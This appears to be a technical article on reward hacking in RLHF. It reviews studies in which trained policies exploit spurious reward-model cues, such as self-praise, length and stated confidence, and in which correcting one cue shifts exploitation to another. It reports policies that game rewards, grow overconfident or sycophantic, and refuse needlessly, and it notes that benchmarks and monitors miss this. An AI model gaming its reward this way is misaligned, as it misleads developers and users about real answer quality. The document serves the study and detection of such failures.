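The policy that learned to praise its own answers lost 8 points on instruction following, but it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the original model and 2 points higher than the policy trained without a bonus. Anyone choosing by Arena-Hard alone would have picked the hacked policy. On health questions, two of the three hacked policies matched the unhacked one on Arena-Hard but did worse on the skill they were trained on.

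Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same patterns as the planted bias. This would explain the result for self-praise after instruction training, but after health training self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score by about 2 points. Arena-Hard scores for such a small model are also low, and differences of a few tenths are probably noise. It is safer to conclude that a general chat benchmark can miss serious hacking. WritingBench was somewhat better at detecting it, since every hacked policy scored below the matching policy trained without a bonus, though in two cases by only 0.1.

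Hacking also took time to appear. Wang and colleagues count it as starting at the step where the gap between the two rewards and the use of the planted feature among high-scoring answers have both passed set thresholds. In the instruction-following runs, it started at about step 116 for certain words, step 301 for format and step 478 for self-praise, so a developer who stopped at step 300 would have found only the first. Policies generally exploited features sooner if those features tended to accompany good answers early in training. This suggests that they would exploit a cue like length early and a cue with little connection to quality much later. The two runs without hacking may have been too short.

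## How optimisation moves to a cue nobody corrected

Correcting a reward model for length leaves its other cues in place, and the policy may then use those more. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues study this side effect in *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026, since revised). They define bias substitution as a correction to one cue changing how much of another the policy shows, without improving its answers.

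### Two cues and one correction

An invented example, not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that are longer or sound more confident, though neither trait makes an answer better. Length and confidence are measured in standard deviations across the starting policy's answers, and their correlation is −0.6 because longer answers tend to contain more caveats. The reward is 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence, and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1.

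If both traits follow a normal distribution, the optimal policy shifts the average of each one by its covariance with the reward, divided by β:

- length: 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.7
- confidence: −0.6 × 1 + 0.5 = −0.1

The answers get longer and slightly less confident, so the developer sees only a length problem. The second row below shows the result of setting the length weight to zero.

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in average length | Shift in average confidence |
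|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncorrected) | 0.5 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| 0 (corrected) | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| −1 (penalised) | 0.5 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| −1 (penalised) | 0 | −1.0 | +0.6 |

After the correction, the reward model's score no longer depends on length, but the policy now sounds half a standard deviation more confident than it did before training. The weight on confidence is 0.5 both with and without the correction. The reward for length had kept the policy from sounding more confident, and removing it let the existing reward for confidence take effect.

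If the reward model puts a weight *a* on length, removing that weight changes the average of any other trait by −*a* × (its covariance with length) / β, regardless of the reward model's weight on that trait. In the last row, the reward model ignores confidence, but a length penalty still makes the policy sound more confident because shorter answers contain fewer caveats. A rise in confidence after a length penalty is therefore weak evidence that the policy is exploiting a reward for confidence.

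### What can happen after a correction

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They ask whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether the average of any other spurious cue did.

| True quality | No other spurious cue changes | Another spurious cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
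| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Overcorrection can have two causes here. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would help, or the cue may have carried real information about quality, in which case a weaker correction would only reduce the damage. A developer can find out which by applying the correction at several strengths between zero and full and checking whether any produces better answers than no correction.

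The definitions compare averages, so they miss a policy that becomes much more confident on some questions and much less on others. They also require each cue to be either spurious or relevant. A partly informative cue such as length usually counts as relevant, so a shift towards it doesn't count as substitution. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge both limits and regard the second as conservative, because it is more likely to make the method miss substitution than to cause a false alarm.

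The definitions can also produce false positives, because they count any change in another cue, including a welcome one. If long answers in the starting policy were also flattering, correcting for length would reduce flattery, and the table would list that as a side effect. A better test is whether the policy shows more of the other cue than before.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

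According to the paper's main theorem, no score computed on a fixed set of test answers, such as accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench, can reliably distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

The proof builds four cases with the same test answers, the same reward model and the same correction. The reward is length + a second cue + quality, and the correction removes length. Only the starting policy differs, in how length correlates with the other two traits. With β = 1, and with 0.1 standing for a small positive number in the proof, the cases are:

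| Correlation of length with the second cue | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the second cue | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All measurements on the test answers are identical in the four cases because none of them involves the starting policy. The outcome depends on that policy, so test scores can't predict it, even with more test answers or more cues.

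In the two middle rows, the policy shows less of the second cue after the correction, which few people would call substitution. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes the second cue increase in both rows without affecting the rest of the proof, so the theorem also holds for the more natural definition of substitution.

The theorem proves only that test scores can mislead, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with the quality of results of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. A benchmark can therefore be a fair guide to which reward model is better overall without showing the effect of a particular correction.

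There is an exception when the test answers come from the starting policy and the developer knows β. Weighting each answer by exp(r/β) then approximates the optimised policy, and the weighted averages show which outcome to expect. This works badly when optimisation favours answers that the starting policy almost never writes, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

The choice of test answers also affects the correction when developers estimate it from those answers. In one of the paper's examples, the reward for length follows a curve, length + length². On answers of average length, the estimated slope is 1.0, so the correction subtracts a reward for length. On answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimated slope is −1.4, so the correction adds a reward for length. With everything else the same, true quality falls by 0.10 under the first correction and rises by 0.14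 under the second.

A companion theorem shows that measuring the outputs of both policies is enough to distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which refer only to those outputs. The hard part in practice is that the developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of spurious cues to track. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a clean result rules out substitution only among the cues on the list.

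### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in a real policy, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and the prompts came from UltraFeedback. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100,

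with λ at 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs at each value. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens cost an answer 8 points.

Each policy then answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated the probability that each answer was right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
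| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Compared with training without a penalty (λ = 0), the strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and MMLU accuracy didn't change significantly. Confidence and accuracy stayed where they started in the λ = 0 runs, which is good evidence that the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the policy.

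The evidence that the policy switched from length to confidence is weaker. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling error is under two points, so most of the interval's width must come from differences between the four runs.

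The strongest penalty also overcorrected, making answers 22 tokens shorter on average than before training. Training without the penalty had lengthened them by only 12 tokens, though the 256-token cap during training may have held length down. At λ = 4, which left answers close to their starting length, the changes in confidence and accuracy were within the margin of error. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to having only four runs, but it may also mean that a moderate correction does little harm.

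They didn't test whether the policy's reward depended more on stated confidence after the penalty. They argue that it probably did, because reward models tend to score confident answers higher and a length penalty discourages hedging. But the UltraFeedback prompts presumably seldom ask for a numerical probability, so the reward model would rarely have had one to reward. Another possible explanation, based on the last row of the two-cue table, is that confidence rises because shorter answers contain fewer caveats.

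Training a policy on the length penalty alone, without the reward model, would help separate these explanations. If accuracy fell by the same amount, the reward model's bias towards confidence couldn't be responsible. Counting refusals and non-answers would also help, because they would lower accuracy without any false claim. Lamparth and colleagues think refusals are an unlikely cause but didn't measure them. They also note that they tested one policy, one reward model and one training set, and that one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded all the trivia answers.

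Sycophancy could have increased as well. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for model and prompt, the replies that sided with the author were 124.5 characters shorter on average. Rewarding brevity might therefore also reward siding with the user. In the GRPO runs, however, the policy showed no clear trend in how often it abandoned correct answers when challenged. The share was 0.58, 0.65 and 0.60 for the three penalties, compared with 0.65 before training. The two results don't conflict, because giving in to a challenge is a different behaviour from taking someone's side in a quarrel.

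### Would added pairs or new weights do the same?

The GRPO remedy subtracted a penalty from the reward during policy training, without retraining the reward model, adding counterfactual pairs or reweighting the data. Subtracting a penalty leaves the reward model's responses to all other cues unchanged, whereas retraining can alter them all.

Suppose the developer in the two-cue example adds so many tied pairs differing only in length that the length weight must be zero, while the original labels still reflect both cues. If training then fits the confidence weight by least squares, that weight becomes 0.5 plus the correlation between the two cues.

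| Correlation between the cues | Correction | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | None | 0.5 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| −0.6 | Length subtracted | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| −0.6 | Retrained with ties | −0.1 | +0.06 | −0.1 |
| +0.6 | None | 0.5 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| +0.6 | Length subtracted | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| +0.6 | Retrained with ties | 1.1 | +0.66 | +1.1 |

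When length and confidence have a correlation of −0.6, retraining avoids the jump in confidence. The labellers preferred long answers, which tended to be less confident, so a reward model that can't use length learns to score confident answers slightly lower instead. This penalty offsets the effect in the GRPO experiment.

When the cues are correlated, retraining does worse than subtraction. The reward model learns to use confidence as a stand-in for length and more than doubles the weight it gives confidence, and optimising against it still produces about half the original growth in length. Because this substitution happens in the reward model, a developer could detect it before training any policy by editing the confidence of some test answers and comparing the scores.

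The example doesn't show which case is more common, because real reward models are not linear and have more than two cues. It does suggest that the GRPO result applies best to remedies that push a cue's weight below zero, which penalty labels can do but tie labels on pairs of equally good answers can't. Reweighting is harder to classify, because giving a pair more weight strengthens the effect of every difference between its two answers. Patterning's push towards needless refusals was a side effect of this kind, though it occurred in the reward model rather than in a policy.

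The paper's theory covers retraining only in part. In an appendix on DPO, Lamparth and colleagues distinguish corrections that edit a finished reward from those that change the data or the loss and retrain. Comparing two policies' outputs works for both kinds. They prove only for edits that fixed tests miss the difference, and say they expect the same for retraining. The proof looks easy to extend to a separate reward model because, however the developer produced that model, its scores on fixed answers don't depend on which policy it will later train.

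### A calibration that passed its own check

A test of two published length corrections comes closer to the remedies that developers use. One of them is the method that Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, designed for reward models that have already been trained. It takes a large set of scored answers, fits a smooth curve that predicts the score from length alone, and subtracts the curve:

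corrected score = r(x, y) − predicted score for an answer of that length.

To find the curve's value at a given length, the method fits a straight line to the answers closest in length, giving the nearest the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers far from the line. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. The correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to label data for DPO, and length-controlled win rates improved in all four combinations of policy and reward model that they tried.

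The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. Where longer answers are better, it therefore removes some of the reward for real quality, as Zhao and colleagues' fitted curve does.

Lamparth and colleagues applied the calibration to five reward models and used the corrected scores for best-of-N. Across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But the results were different among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers best-of-N compares. In the last column, 50% means that the selected answers were as good as those chosen with the original scores.

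| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation with length, before | Same-prompt correlation with length, after | Length-controlled win rate against the original selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

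After calibration, all four newer models tended to score the longer answer to a prompt lower.

In another invented example, a factual question has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and an essay prompt has answers of 500 and 600 words that both score 3. Length doesn't affect the reward model's scores within either prompt. But a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.47 points per 100 words, because the prompt with longer answers also has higher scores. Subtracting this line to correct for length bias makes the longer answer to each prompt score 0.47 points lower than the shorter one.

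On the GSM8K maths problems, the error went the other way, and all five calibrated models favoured longer solutions to the same problem. Harder problems may have both longer solutions and lower scores, which would make the fitted curve slope downwards. Best-of-N accuracy with AllenAI's model fell by 3.6 points.

This is convincing evidence that a correlation across a whole dataset is a poor check on a length correction. It isn't evidence of substitution, because nobody measured other cues in the selected answers, and Lamparth and colleagues say the two losses could equally be overcorrection. The harm was also small and irregular. The five win rates average 49.7%, and the reward model with the strongest new penalty on length had the largest gain. The re-test used one fixed setting for all five reward models, although Huang and colleagues' method lets users adjust the strength of the correction.

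The other method, from Fein and colleagues, compares long and short answers to the same prompt and removes a length direction from the reward model's hidden state. On AlpacaEval, it moved the same-prompt correlation towards zero in all five models and improved the selected answers in four of them, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. For AllenAI's model, however, its win rate was 46.2%, the worst result for either method. Three of the five people who wrote *Reward Bias Substitution* also developed this method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

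### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none had reported enough to establish success by their definition.

| What the evidence shows | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| The policy improved, but the work didn't report changes in a stated set of other cues | 12 |
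| No measure of how the policy's true quality changed | 13 |

Two of the five works in the group, by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues, tested length balancing, the simplest form of reweighting. Their results fit overcorrection, but neither team tracked another cue, so harmful substitution is equally possible. The other three are a DPO method with a length penalty by Park and colleagues and the two methods in the best-of-N re-test. For those two methods, the loss of quality comes from the re-test itself.

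RRM adds pairs made from answers to other prompts. The paper also says that the method's guarantee against artefacts holds only if the assumed causal graph is right and an answer written for another prompt really deserves to lose. This doesn't show that RRM causes substitution.

A work fails this survey's demanding standard if it does not measure other cues, whether or not those cues moved, so the failure of all 30 works is weak evidence of how often substitution occurs. The more useful finding is that none of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policy's answers were, although shortening answers is likely to remove caveats. Adding that measurement to a future study would take little extra work.

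There are still few direct reports of substitution in language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which policies trained by PPO with a fixed length penalty still got worse late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusal. That study gave examples of the refusals but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

### Correcting many cues at once

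Defenders of RRM and Crome can reply that the argument is about fixing one cue at a time. In the two-cue example, setting both weights to zero removes the spurious reward, so optimisation leaves both averages unchanged. A method that suppresses every cue unrelated to the prompt would do this without a list of cues, but the paper contains no experiment on such a method.

Lamparth and colleagues answer that covering more cues leaves fewer for the policy to exploit, but they can't show that none remain. The developer still has to measure the policy's outputs, because a reward model that gives cues zero weight on the test answers may not do so on the answers the policy later writes. These methods also leave some cues uncorrected by design. RRM, for example, doesn't correct for agreement with the user. Removing several related cues together can also discard information that they share. For example,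 a caveat that makes an answer longer and less confident may also be correct.

The reply is stronger when the method also monitors the policy. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extend InfoRM in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. InfoRM compresses a reward model's internal representation so that it keeps mainly what predicts people's preferences. They found that answers showing reward hacking lie far from the starting policy's answers in this compressed space. They measure this with Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations and allows for correlations between dimensions. During training, their method penalises distant answers and tracks the share that lie so far out that fewer than 1% of ordinary answers should reach that distance.

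None of this requires a list of cues, and the monitor uses the policy's own outputs, in line with the companion theorem. Miao and colleagues report consistent gains over ordinary reward models with GPT-4 as the judge, and further gains when they add the distance penalty. But the InfoRM policy collapsed in Yang and colleagues' maths test, so compression alone isn't a reliable safeguard.

The monitor may also miss the moderate shifts that concern Lamparth and colleagues. If one trait follows a normal distribution and its average moves by half a standard deviation, as confidence does in the two-cue example, the share of answers beyond the 1% cut-off rises only to about 2%. Measuring the trait directly would detect this shift easily, because with 400 answers from each policy, the standard error of the difference in averages is about 0.07 standard deviations. But the developer would have to choose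 to measure confidence.
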